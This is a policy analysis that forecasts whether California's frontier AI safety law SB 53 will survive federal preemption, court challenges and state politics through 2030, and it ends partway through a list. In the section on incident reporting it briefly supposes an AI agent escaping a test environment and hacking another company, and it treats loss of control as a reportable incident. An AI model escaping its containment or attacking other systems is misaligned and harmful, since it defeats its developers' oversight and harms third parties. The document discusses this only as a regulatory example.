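| Who is a "large" developer | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months |
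| Safety framework | Publish it, follow it and review it every year | The same, plus minimum requirements set by the Commerce Department |
| Report on each new model | Basic facts; large developers add risk assessments | Much the same |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for the same imminent risk |
| Stolen weights or loss of control | Reportable if they cause death or injury | Reportable even if nobody is hurt |
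| Summaries of risks from internal use | Every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule | Every three months, unless Commerce agrees to another schedule |
| Outside checks | The developer explains how it uses outside evaluators | A yearly compliance audit; assessments at least every six months for the largest developers |
| Whistleblowers | Protection from retaliation and an anonymous internal channel | No provision |
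| Power to stop a model | None | The Commerce Secretary can suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues |

SB 53 would usually not require a report if an AI agent escaped a test environment and hacked another company without injuring anyone. The FRONTIER Act's wider definition of an incident includes "loss of control" with no condition about harm, so the developer would probably have to report within 72 hours. The bill doesn't define loss of control, which leaves some room for argument.

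The two laws would also cover slightly different companies. A start-up with $100 million in revenue that has spent $3 billion on AI would be a large developer under the federal bill but not under SB 53. The reverse would be true of a company with $600 million in annual revenue that trained a frontier model but spent less than $1 billion on AI over three years. Such companies are probably rare because frontier models are so expensive to train.

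The bill's most ambitious part applies to "very large" developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months. Each would have to hire a federally licensed organisation to judge whether its safety measures are adequate. Unlike SB 53, the bill sets a standard that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk.

However, the bill sets no specific penalty for rejecting an assessor's advice, though it does penalize failing to hire an assessor, refusing it access or not responding to its reports. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) identifies a similar gap in the June draft. The July text partly closes the gap by requiring an assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk to refer the case within 72 hours to the Commerce Secretary, who may then suspend the model.

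### What a ceiling would leave of SB 53

Section 9(b) of the July bill, a ceiling preemption clause, would stop states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and the reporting of safety incidents to governments. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws as targets of the clause.

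Most of SB 53 falls in those areas. The published framework and the report on each new model are disclosures about catastrophic risk. Incident reports and the quarterly summaries of internal risk go to a state agency, so they would also be displaced. What survived would mainly be whistleblower protection, because Section 9 covers what a developer discloses or has audited, not how it treats its employees. People who report dangers would still be protected, but California would no longer have its own framework or incident requirements whose violation they could report.

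Because the federal bill has equivalent duties, SB 53 would count as "carried over".

California could argue that the word "new" in Section 9(b) exempts SB 53, because the law has been in force since January 2026 and Congress only meant to stop states from adding to what they had. But the clause bars states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, which would make little sense if every existing law were exempt. The summary from Trahan's office also weakens California's argument. A court would probably side with the developers, but the summary is not part of the statute, and a lawsuit could take years.

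Section 9(c) preserves generally applicable laws, rules on how people use AI, and laws that protect minors. California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI could therefore continue to the extent it relies on ordinary nuisance and unfair-competition law. Any claim that used a breach of SB 53 to prove an "unlawful" business practice could be preempted.

The California Attorney General would also gain a power to sue under the federal Act, after opting in to receive reports under it. But if the US Attorney General sued over the same violation, any existing state suit would have to pause, and no state could start a new one while the federal case was pending. A federal administration that wanted to protect a company could therefore file a half-hearted case to delay California's. If a court then dismissed the federal case without a binding decision on the merits, California could resume its own.

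The bill might also leave a gap of several months in which companies have no enforceable framework duty under either law. Section 9 has no delayed start, so it would apply as soon as the president signed the bill. Large developers would then have a year to publish their federal frameworks, and Commerce would have 180 days to set up incident reporting. If the president signed the bill in March 2029, the framework deadline would be March 2030, and the gap would include the forecast date. Anyone writing a question about 2030 should specify whether a duty counts as carried over if Congress has enacted it but companies don't yet have to meet it.

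### What a floor would leave

Trahan has since moved away from the ceiling. On 19 November 2026 she released an outline, but not the full text, of a revised bill with "floor preemption". The bill would preempt weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

A federal floor might not protect SB 53, which is weaker than the July bill on incident deadlines, outside audits and penalties. If the revised bill keeps those provisions, much of SB 53 could fall below the floor.

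The result depends on how courts compare the laws. If they compare the laws as a whole, federal law might displace all of SB 53 except perhaps its whistleblower rules. If they compare each provision separately, the federal 72-hour deadline would replace California's 15-day deadline, and any stricter Californian provision would stay. A third possibility is that state duties remain whenever a company can obey both laws. SB 53 would then stay in force but add little, because a developer that reports within 72 hours also meets the 15-day deadline.

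Companies would have to publish frameworks and report incidents under all three versions. The main difference is that a floor would let California go further, such as by amending SB 53 to require reports within 48 hours or adding a duty that Congress left out, while the July bill's ceiling would prevent both.

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, also cite a Politico report that Trahan may advance the revised bill without its Republican co-author, Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

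### No three-year limit in the current bill

Under the June draft, both the state freeze and the federal transparency and audit duties would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed them. The July FRONTIER Act's preemption has no expiry date and would last until Congress changed it.

Some public criticism still refers to the older June draft of the federal bill. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, attacked that draft's three-year provision, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI". His point about the pace of change applies even more to a permanent ceiling.

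If negotiators bring back the three-year limit, its effect on the forecast will depend on when the ban is signed. A three-year ban signed on 20 December 2026 would expire on 20 December 2029, so California could enforce SB 53 again just before the forecast date of 1 January 2030. A ban signed after 1 January 2027 would still be in force on that date, unless Congress backdated it or chose a shorter term. The limit would therefore barely improve SB 53's chances in 2030, though it could greatly improve them for 2031.

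Temporary bans can also become permanent. Congress passed a three-year moratorium on new state taxes on internet access in 1998, extended it several times and made it permanent in 2016.

### The votes after November 2026

By Lau and colleagues' count of 1 December, Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. That count leaves out three of the 435 House seats, so the final Democratic total will be between 259 and 262. Hakeem Jeffries is set to become speaker in January, and Chuck Schumer will lead the Senate majority.

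A bill needs 218 votes in a full House. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to end a filibuster, so a united Democratic caucus would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. For that, Democrats would need 28 to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

These numbers affect different bills in different ways.

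**A ban with no federal duties** would have to get past Democratic leaders, who will decide what reaches the floor in both chambers, even though the president would gladly sign it. If they allowed a vote, a united Republican party would still need at least 42 House Democrats and 16 Democratic senators to pass it. Without a majority, Republicans also can't repeat their 2025 attempt to use a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority.

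**A ceiling in exchange for federal duties**, like the July FRONTIER Act, would be easier to pass. It could attract enough members of both parties to reach 60 votes in the Senate, and it would give the White House the single national standard it wants. The main obstacle is now among Democrats, since Trahan herself is rewriting the ceiling as a floor. Democrats who expect a friendlier president in 2029 also have a reason to wait. The White House could object to the bill's duties while welcoming the preemption.

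**A floor with federal duties** could pass the House on Democratic votes alone, but it would have trouble winning the votes of four Republican senators. The president has also asked for a minimally burdensome standard that states may not exceed. He could still sign the bill after a serious AI accident, or if it were part of a larger bill he wanted. If he vetoed it, Congress looks very unlikely to override him, because many Republicans would see the law as adding federal rules without removing state ones.

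| Kind of bill | Hardest obstacle in 2027–28 | What happens to SB 53 if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ban with no federal duties | Democratic leaders in both chambers | Gone, except for anything outside the ban |
| Ceiling with federal duties | Getting Democrats to give up stronger state laws | Mostly displaced; main duties carried over |
| Floor with federal duties | 60 Senate votes, then the president's signature | In force or partly displaced; main duties continue |

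The obstacles change in January 2029, when a new Congress meets on the 3rd and a new president takes office on the 20th, leaving a little over 11 months before the forecast date. Under a Democratic president, a floor would no longer face a veto threat. A Republican president with majorities in both chambers could revive the ceiling or the bare ban. Either party would still need votes from the other to reach 60 in the Senate, unless it held 60 seats, ended the filibuster or fitted its bill into the budget process. Senate rules exclude provisions with little effect on the budget from that process, so it is poorly suited to passing safety duties.

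The outgoing Congress could also act. Republicans control both chambers until 3 January 2027, and the year-end defence bill is their most obvious chance to pass preemption. Lau and colleagues describe the bargaining as of 1 December as being over chip exports to China, with both Speaker Mike Johnson and Jeffries supporting new restrictions. They don't mention preemption. Leaders could still add it to the final text, but the same Congress kept it out of the defence bill a year earlier.

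### What people in the debate expect

Charlie Bullock, who works on AI law and describes himself as "an AI safety guy", wants a federal law but thought the June draft was worse than nothing as written because it would preempt too many state laws. It covered state laws "specifically regulating" AI development, and he expected courts to consider a law's effect as well as its wording. He based this on cases such as *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court stopped California from regulating slaughterhouses by banning the sale of their meat. He thought the draft would also have preempted Texas's ban on developing systems to produce child sexual abuse material, and possibly child-safety rules for chatbots.

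He worried even more about laws that states had not yet written. He saw state frontier laws as a first step and thought a freeze would block stronger ones in 2027, 2028 and 2029, just as the risks grew. But he said it would be a very reasonable compromise for Congress to replace state transparency, audit and incident rules "one-to-one" with robust federal ones. The July bill comes close to this, since the three areas where it would preempt state law roughly match the duties it would impose.

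Bullock's case for federal action is also a reason to think a federal replacement could be stronger than SB 53. He pointed out that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complies with the Californian law by publishing a bare-bones framework, and that California has no realistic way to demand more. The Commerce Department could set minimum standards, but it would have to choose to use that power, and Bullock doubted that its secretary, Howard Lutnick, would make it a priority.

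Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, said in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) that as states pass differing laws, "the longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption". Each new state law gives more people something to defend, but it also gives companies another reason to lobby for a national rule. For frontier safety, that added incentive to lobby may be fairly small for now, because Bullock found the transparency provisions of the Californian, New York and Illinois laws substantially identical.

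Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, told Keith's panel that companies want one harmonised national approach, not preemption "for its own sake". He mainly cited conflicting definitions and compliance costs, which he said fall hardest on small businesses. The small-business argument is weaker for SB 53, which places most of its duties on large developers. CCIA also claims that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about AI adoption and productivity.

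Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them. He argued that a federal law that strong could set a common standard, and that courts could use ordinary conflict preemption where a company can't obey both federal and state law. Fiefia would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave child safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. SB 53 covers catastrophic risk, so his position protects the law less than it first seems to.

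All three panellists doubted that Congress would act quickly. Fiefia was not confident that it could pass a comprehensive law within 12 months, Butler didn't expect a signed bill in that time, and Schruers expected some movement but questioned how comprehensive it would be. Their agreement is useful evidence because they want different outcomes, but it is much weaker evidence about 2028 or 2029. Congress could still pass a narrow bill on frontier AI.

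### How Congress treated earlier technologies

Congress has sometimes overridden a leading state quickly. California passed a strict law against unsolicited email in September 2003, and that December Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act, which displaced most of the state law before it took effect. Vermont required labels on genetically engineered food from 1 July 2016, and four weeks later President Obama signed a federal disclosure law that overrode Vermont's.

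In other cases, Congress has not overridden state laws. California's law requiring companies to tell people about data breaches took effect in 2003. By 2018 every state had such a law, and Congress had still not replaced them with a general national standard. California passed a broad consumer privacy law in 2018, and several federal privacy bills have failed since. The House passed a bill in 2017 to stop states from setting their own performance standards for self-driving cars, but the Senate never did.

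Congress overrode state law in two of these five cases, both within about two years of the state passing its law. The cases are well-known examples rather than a systematic sample, so two in five is not a reliable probability for SB 53. They do suggest that preemption tends to come early, often around the time a state law starts to have practical effects, or not for a very long time. SB 53 has already been in force for most of a year.

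The two quick overrides are also poor precedents for SB 53. Food companies faced the cost of special packaging for one small state, and email marketers faced a Californian law that would have banned much of their business. SB 53 mostly requires a few very rich companies to publish documents and report accidents, so they have less reason to make overriding it their top demand. Both earlier overrides had enough bipartisan support to pass the Senate.

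The spam and food-label laws are more useful as a guide to what follows an override. In each case Congress replaced state rules with a federal one that critics called weaker. Congress could also take a middle course, as it did in 1967, when it took over emission standards for new cars but let California apply for permission to keep stricter ones. None of the main AI proposals includes such an exemption for California, but one could end a deadlock between those who want a federal minimum that states can exceed and those who want a limit that they can't.

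### A rough estimate

The following probabilities are assumptions about whether a federal law that displaces SB 53's framework and incident-reporting duties will be in effect on 1 January 2030.

- December 2026 to 3 January 2027: 2%. The old Congress has very little time, and the defence-bill talks appear to be about other things.
- The rest of 2027 and 2028: 12%. A trade between the parties is possible, but Democrats can hold out for a floor and the president can refuse one.
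- 2029, if nothing has passed by then: 8%. The new government could be more willing, but has less than a year.

The chance that all three periods pass without such a law is 0.98 × 0.88 × 0.92, or about 79%, so the chance of an override is about 21%. If we also assume that four in five overrides would come with equivalent federal duties, there would be about a 17% chance that Congress replaces SB 53 with those duties and a 4% chance that it displaces SB 53 without replacing it. These estimates don't account for what courts or California might do.

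The total depends most on the 2027–28 figure. Doubling that figure from 12% to 24% would raise the total to about 31%. If Obernolte and Trahan agreed on a text again, especially one that kept a ceiling, that would be a good reason to raise the figure. If Trahan's floor bill advanced with no Republican support, the figure should probably fall.

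## Whether courts or federal agencies will block SB 53

Even without an act of Congress, a court could block SB 53, a federal agency could claim that existing law overrides it, or the federal government could pressure California into giving it up. In December 2025, President Trump ordered his agencies to try all three approaches against state AI laws. By the end of November 2026, there was no public sign that the Justice Department had sued over SB 53 or that the Commerce Department had put it on a list of laws to challenge.

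### What Executive Order 14365 set in motion

The order's text in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives five agencies or groups of agencies something to do:

- The Attorney General had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws.
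- Commerce also had 90 days to make states with listed laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their own grants.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had 90 days to explain when that law overrides state rules that make AI models alter "truthful outputs".
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, starting within 90 days of the Commerce list.

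The order names only one state law, Colorado's. But Commerce's list must include laws that may violate the First Amendment by forcing developers to disclose information, and most of SB 53's requirements are disclosure duties. The FCC's standard would also cover disclosure.

Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the task force on 9 January 2026, but it had filed no lawsuits by March, according to Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026). Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on 24 April that Commerce and the FTC had missed their 11 March deadlines. The FTC published a proposal in July. No Commerce list had appeared by late November, so the FCC's deadline period had not started.

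In October, Bondi's successor, Todd Blanche, merged the task force into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, which took over its staff and open matters, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The new task force mainly targets foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters who misuse AI. It also coordinates the civil lawsuits the department brings over advanced AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The department can therefore still sue California, but it no longer has a unit dedicated solely to such lawsuits.

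The Justice Department can also support a company's lawsuit instead of filing its own. In August 2026 it filed a statement backing xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" tools, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

### The threat to broadband money

The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD) is a $42.5 billion federal fund for extending high-speed internet. The threat applies to about $21 billion in "non-deployment" money, which is left over after states pay to build networks. In September the agency that runs BEAD assigned some of it to a new round of bidding and said that more guidance wasn't coming right away (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). States were still waiting at the end of the month (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*).

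The condition is legally weak because Congress created the program and set its terms, as Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union argued in Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump's AI 'framework' order* (2026). Representative Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the responsible House committee, told the agency that executive orders don't supersede federal law, according to Community Networks' *BEAD 'Non-Deployment' Fund Guidance A No Show, Creating More Delays*.

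California also has little to lose. It accepted $1.4 billion in deployment money in November, as Neenan (2026) reported in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*. That leaves at most about $460 million of its original allocation of about $1.86 billion, while the state's general fund spends well over $200 billion a year. Consumer advocates had urged California to refuse the money because they feared its conditions would nullify the state's net neutrality law, which stops internet providers from favouring some traffic. California said it still wanted to enforce the law.

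A larger threat could come from other grants. The order suggests making them conditional on a binding agreement by the state not to enforce listed AI laws while it receives the money. If California signed an agreement that covered 2028 and 2029, SB 53 would still be law, but the state would not enforce it in those years.

### Whether an agency can preempt SB 53

Implied preemption, which needs no preemption clause, applies when federal law occupies a whole field, when a company cannot obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs Congress's goals. No federal statute or regulation sets safety duties for frontier models, so SB 53 has little to conflict with.

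The FTC tried to create a conflict between federal and state law on 1 July 2026, when it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement based on the FTC Act's ban on deceptive practices. National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* explains the reasoning: users expect an AI system to aim for accurate answers, so a company that quietly steers them towards another goal may be deceiving users, even if a state law requires the steering. When it announced the proposal, the FTC (2026) called a law like Colorado's "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

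The FTC's argument has a gap even against Colorado's law. The FTC accepts that a prominent enough disclosure would prevent the deception, so a company could obey both laws by telling users what it does. The law firm Steptoe also notes that the proposal is guidance, not a binding rule. A regulation can preempt state law if Congress gave the agency power to issue it, but in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the Supreme Court refused to defer to a drug regulator's mere statement that its rules overrode state lawsuits. The digital rights group EFF (2026) and its co-signatories told the FTC that it cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has left in place, and that policing the accuracy of AI outputs would itself violate the First Amendment.

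The FTC's theory barely applies to SB 53 in any case. The law does not require a model to change its answers. A developer's own framework might call for a model to refuse questions about biological weapons, but SB 53 requires the developer to publish that framework, so the steering would not be hidden. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, much as the FTC Act would. At most, the theory could affect how a developer carries out one safety measure.

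A better precedent for the government is *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003). California had required insurers to disclose policies they sold in Europe before and during the Holocaust, and the Supreme Court struck the law down, 5 to 4, because it interfered with the president's foreign policy. The Justice Department could argue that SB 53 interferes with competition against China. If a court agreed, it could void all the disclosure duties at once. But the president in *Garamendi* had signed agreements with other governments on the same insurance claims, and SB 53 doesn't conflict with any comparable agreement, so a court would have to extend the case very far to cover a general wish to win a technology race.

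An FCC disclosure standard would overlap with SB 53 much more than the FTC's statement does, but Congress gave the FCC power over communications networks, not AI developers. In *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let California enforce its net neutrality law because the FCC had given up the authority it would need to preempt the law. The FCC never had authority over AI models, so its claim to preempt SB 53 would be weaker still.

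California could still choose to accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own, but that would affect only one duty.

### The dormant Commerce Clause

The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states. Courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against or excessively burden that trade, even where Congress has passed no law. This limit is called the "dormant" Commerce Clause, and the executive order lists it first among the grounds for suing states.

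SB 53 treats Californian and out-of-state developers alike, so a challenger would have to rely on the law's burden on interstate trade or its reach beyond California. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court can strike down an even-handed law if that burden is clearly excessive compared with the law's local benefits. Writing frameworks and reports costs very little compared with training a frontier model. The argument that developers face a "patchwork" of state laws is also weak for now, because AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as all built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

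The strongest precedent for arguing that SB 53 reaches too far beyond California is *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christie's* (2015). California required sellers who lived in the state to pay artists a royalty even when they sold the art elsewhere, and the Ninth Circuit held that the state could not regulate those outside sales. SB 53's definition of a frontier developer doesn't require a connection to California, so a company that trained its model in Texas and sold nothing in California would have a good argument that the law can't apply to it.

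However, every leading American developer has customers in California. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all of that pork came from other states. A state may set conditions for its own market even if companies then change what they do everywhere. In *Sam Francis*, the court struck down only the clause on sales outside the state. If a challenge to SB 53 succeeded, a court would most likely take a similar approach and exempt only developers with no business in California, so the law would still cover almost everyone it covers now.

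### The First Amendment and compelled disclosure

The First Amendment is a more serious danger to SB 53. It limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court held that California probably could not force pregnancy clinics to post notices about state services. But under an exception from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state can usually require a company to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its own services if the burden is reasonable. The outcome of a First Amendment challenge to SB 53 would depend largely on whether the law's disclosures fit that exception.

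Two Ninth Circuit rulings from 2024 would be the most useful precedents for a challenge to SB 53. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court found that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech, extremism and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it blocked a requirement to assess and report the risk that an online service would expose children to harmful content. California did not plan to publish those assessments, so a court may block a reporting requirement even if the reports stay confidential. In November 2025, the Ninth Circuit paused a California law on reporting climate-related financial risks while it considered an appeal, but left a companion law on reporting emissions in force.

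California's best reply is that those social media laws regulated speech by pushing companies to take positions on what their users say, whereas SB 53 addresses whether a product could help kill people or escape its developer's control. Regulators often require safety data on drugs, cars and chemicals, and few people consider that compelled opinion. But a test result is easier to defend as fact than a judgement that a catastrophe is unlikely, so some of the law's duties are more vulnerable to legal challenge than others. The ratings below are judgements, not court findings.

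| Duty in SB 53 | Exposure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about each new model | Low | Plain facts about a product |
| Published safety framework | Moderate | Mostly describes the developer's own procedures, but also requires a view on which risks matter |
| Published summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | High | Requires an opinion on a disputed subject |
| Summaries of internal-use risk sent to the state | Moderate | Also an opinion, though the public doesn't see it |
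| Incident reports | Low | Mostly facts about something that happened |
| Following the published framework | Low | Regulates conduct |
| Whistleblower protection | Very low | Restricts retaliation and compels almost no speech |

If a court blocked only the published risk summaries, SB 53 would clearly survive. Blocking the duty to publish a framework would be much worse, because a developer that published none would have no legally binding framework to follow. Even then, incident reporting and whistleblower protection could continue under the severability clause. The social media case ended in a similar way. In February 2025 California settled with X, giving up the contested reports but keeping the duty to publish terms of service.

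A free speech challenge would probably need a developer willing to sue, because the rights belong to developers and the federal government would struggle to assert them on their behalf. Bateman, Leicht and colleagues (2025) note in *The Most Likely Outcomes of Trump's Order Targeting State AI Laws* that SB 53 was a compromise with industry support and that undoing it could leave companies worse off. xAI is the obvious candidate to sue, since it has already challenged AI laws in Colorado and Minnesota. But it complies with SB 53 by publishing a thin framework, so it would gain little from winning.

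A company accused by California of violating SB 53 could also raise the First Amendment as a defence. Every attempt to enforce the law therefore makes a constitutional ruling more likely, and the November 2026 case against OpenAI could lead to one if the claims are based on SB 53.

### How Colorado changed its law before any ruling

Colorado's 2024 AI Act required companies to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" by high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. It was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. xAI and the Justice Department both sued. On 14 May, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mainly requires giving people notice, according to Broadband Breakfast. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

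The replacement ended the duties that the lawsuits challenged, so the challengers got much of what they wanted without proving a constitutional violation. Bateman and colleagues wrote in December 2025, months before the Justice Department sued anyone, that Colorado had already delayed the law and was working on amendments. The lawsuits therefore didn't start the state's retreat, though they may have sped it up or made it larger.

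The FTC's July proposal centred on a law that Colorado had already repealed, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026).

### The White House letter to Utah

The administration stopped a Utah bill without going to court. HB 286, from Republican Doug Fiefia, had the same computing threshold as SB 53 and almost the same revenue threshold for its heaviest duties. It would have required public safety plans, incident reports within 15 days and whistleblower protections. It would also have required child protection plans for popular chatbots, according to Broadband Breakfast.

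The bill passed a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The one-page letter gave no legal justification, according to Roll Call. The bill then died in the Senate. The timing suggests the letter mattered, though bills die for many other reasons. Fiefia had defied the White House but still won a Republican primary in June, beating a sitting state senator by 69.5% to 30.5%.

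HB 286 was so similar to SB 53 that the letter probably reflects the administration's view of the Californian law too. Because the administration appears to dislike SB 53, the absence of a federal lawsuit against it after almost a year is more informative. The administration had either found no case it wanted to bring or decided that other targets were easier.

Pressure had some effect in other states. The threat to broadband funding led Virginia lawmakers to hold back on AI bills, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 new state AI laws by 1 July, down from 121 by the same date in 2025. The number of states passing them fell more sharply, from 39 to 29. But he found no simple link between the decline and either party control or the amount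 of broadband money at stake.

### Whether pressure could work in California

California differs from Colorado and Utah in ways that favour SB 53. Colorado was still debating a law that had not taken effect and would have burdened a wide range of businesses. SB 53 is already in force, and its main duties fall on a few rich developers, most of whom have accepted it. The Utah letter may have swayed Republican legislators, who had reasons to please a Republican president. California's Democratic leaders have more to gain from fighting him, though they could still amend the law for their own reasons.

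But California has paused enforcement of a law under federal pressure before. The Justice Department sued over the state's net neutrality law on the day Governor Jerry Brown signed it in September 2018. Within a month, California agreed not to enforce the law while a related case continued. The department dropped its suit in February 2021, after a new president took office. The state began enforcing the law soon afterwards, about two and a half years after Brown signed it.

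A similar agreement over SB 53, signed in 2027, could easily last through 2029. But California would have less reason to sign one than it did in 2018, because SB 53 is already in effect and doesn't contradict a recent FCC decision, as the state's net neutrality law did. A new president in January 2029 could also end a federal suit before the forecast date, although a company's suit would continue.

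### What Carnegie's analysts and EPIC expected

Four analysts at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, published their expectations four days after Trump signed the order. Several have held up well. Jon Bateman thought that disclosure laws such as SB 53 would attract scrutiny but that the administration would struggle in court. Anton Leicht thought the order was more likely to harden opposition in Congress until after the midterm elections than to produce a law. Scott Singer expected states to remain central to American AI policy and New York to move towards California's approach. New York's governor signed its frontier law within days, and Illinois has since enacted one.

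Singer's most specific prediction was that the order would most likely lead to a federal incident-reporting system, but none was in place by late November 2026. The FRONTIER Act would create one, but through Congress rather than the order. Singer also said the rest of the order had no real force. He may still prove right in court, where no judge has ruled on the order's legal theories, but he probably underestimated the effect of threats before a judge rules. Alasdair Phillips-Robins was closer in predicting that the order might discourage some Republican state legislators.

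EPIC made a legal claim more than a forecast. Its director, Alan Butler, wrote in December 2025 that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws, and EPIC (2026) told the FTC in July that it was false to suggest that companies might break federal law by complying with state AI laws. Nothing has contradicted EPIC's legal claim so far, as no court has struck down a state AI law on the order's theories. But Colorado shows that a state could give up protections EPIC wanted to keep even if EPIC is right about presidential power.

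### Putting numbers on the risk

These probabilities are assumptions:

- There is a 50% chance that a company or the Justice Department seriously challenges SB 53 in court before 2030, including as a defence in an enforcement case.
- If that happens, there is a 30% chance that a court order blocking at least one duty is in effect on 1 January 2030.
- If such an order exists, there is a 20% chance that it covers both the framework and incident-reporting duties.

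Together they give a 15% chance (0.5 × 0.3) that a court is blocking some part of SB 53 on the date, made up of 3% for both main duties and 12% for something narrower. These figures include the chance that a judge accepts an agency's claim of preemption. A further 3% seems reasonable for an agreement in which California promises not to enforce the law.

The 30% is the most uncertain figure, and it depends heavily on how the Ninth Circuit and the Supreme Court treat compelled risk reports in other industries. A ruling that such reports are ordinary factual disclosures could justify lowering it to 15%. If the courts treated them as compelled opinion, 50% would be more reasonable, and the order would also be more likely to cover the framework duty.

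## Whether California will keep and enforce SB 53

Even if Congress and the courts leave SB 53 in place, California could repeal it, rewrite it or not enforce it. After the November 2026 elections, repeal looks very unlikely and a stricter rewrite looks likely. Enforcement is much harder to predict, because the attorney general brought his first big AI safety lawsuit under other laws.

### Provisions that invite changes

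SB 53 is an ordinary statute, so the legislature can amend or repeal it by majority vote if the governor signs the bill. Lawmakers will also have a regular reason to reopen it, because the California Department of Technology must make nonbinding recommendations by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The threshold of 10^26 operations is the most likely to change, because more companies will cross it as computing gets cheaper.

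The clause making SB 53 yield to federal law matters less, because valid federal law would override state law anyway. If Congress preempted SB 53 for a few years, California wouldn't need to repeal it, and SB 53 would apply again once the federal law expired.

California's Office of Emergency Services could weaken SB 53 without any vote by issuing a regulation that lets developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead. The federal rule doesn't have to require that reports go to California, so the state could see fewer of the incidents even if the reporting duty stays in its law.

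*The Safe Harbor Trap*, a post by the blogger nomadsvagabonds, describes an August 2025 letter in which OpenAI's Chris Lehane argued that developers who comply with federal and international frameworks should get a "safe harbor" from California's rules. SB 53 allows this only for federal incident reporting. The legislature could quietly weaken the law by extending the exemption to safety frameworks and model reports.

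### Stricter bills in 2026

For now, California is moving toward stricter rules. SB 53 is a reduced version of SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 after the tech industry objected. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, predicted in February 2026 that the third-party audits he had dropped could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

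Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence. On 18 September he issued an executive order that revived parts of a bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In the order, he also told agencies to speed up the two auditing laws and asked a group of experts for further changes, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

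Neither auditing law appears to make a frontier developer hire an auditor. The experts' recommendations, which Newsom released on 18 November, would. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists proposals that would:

- cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours;
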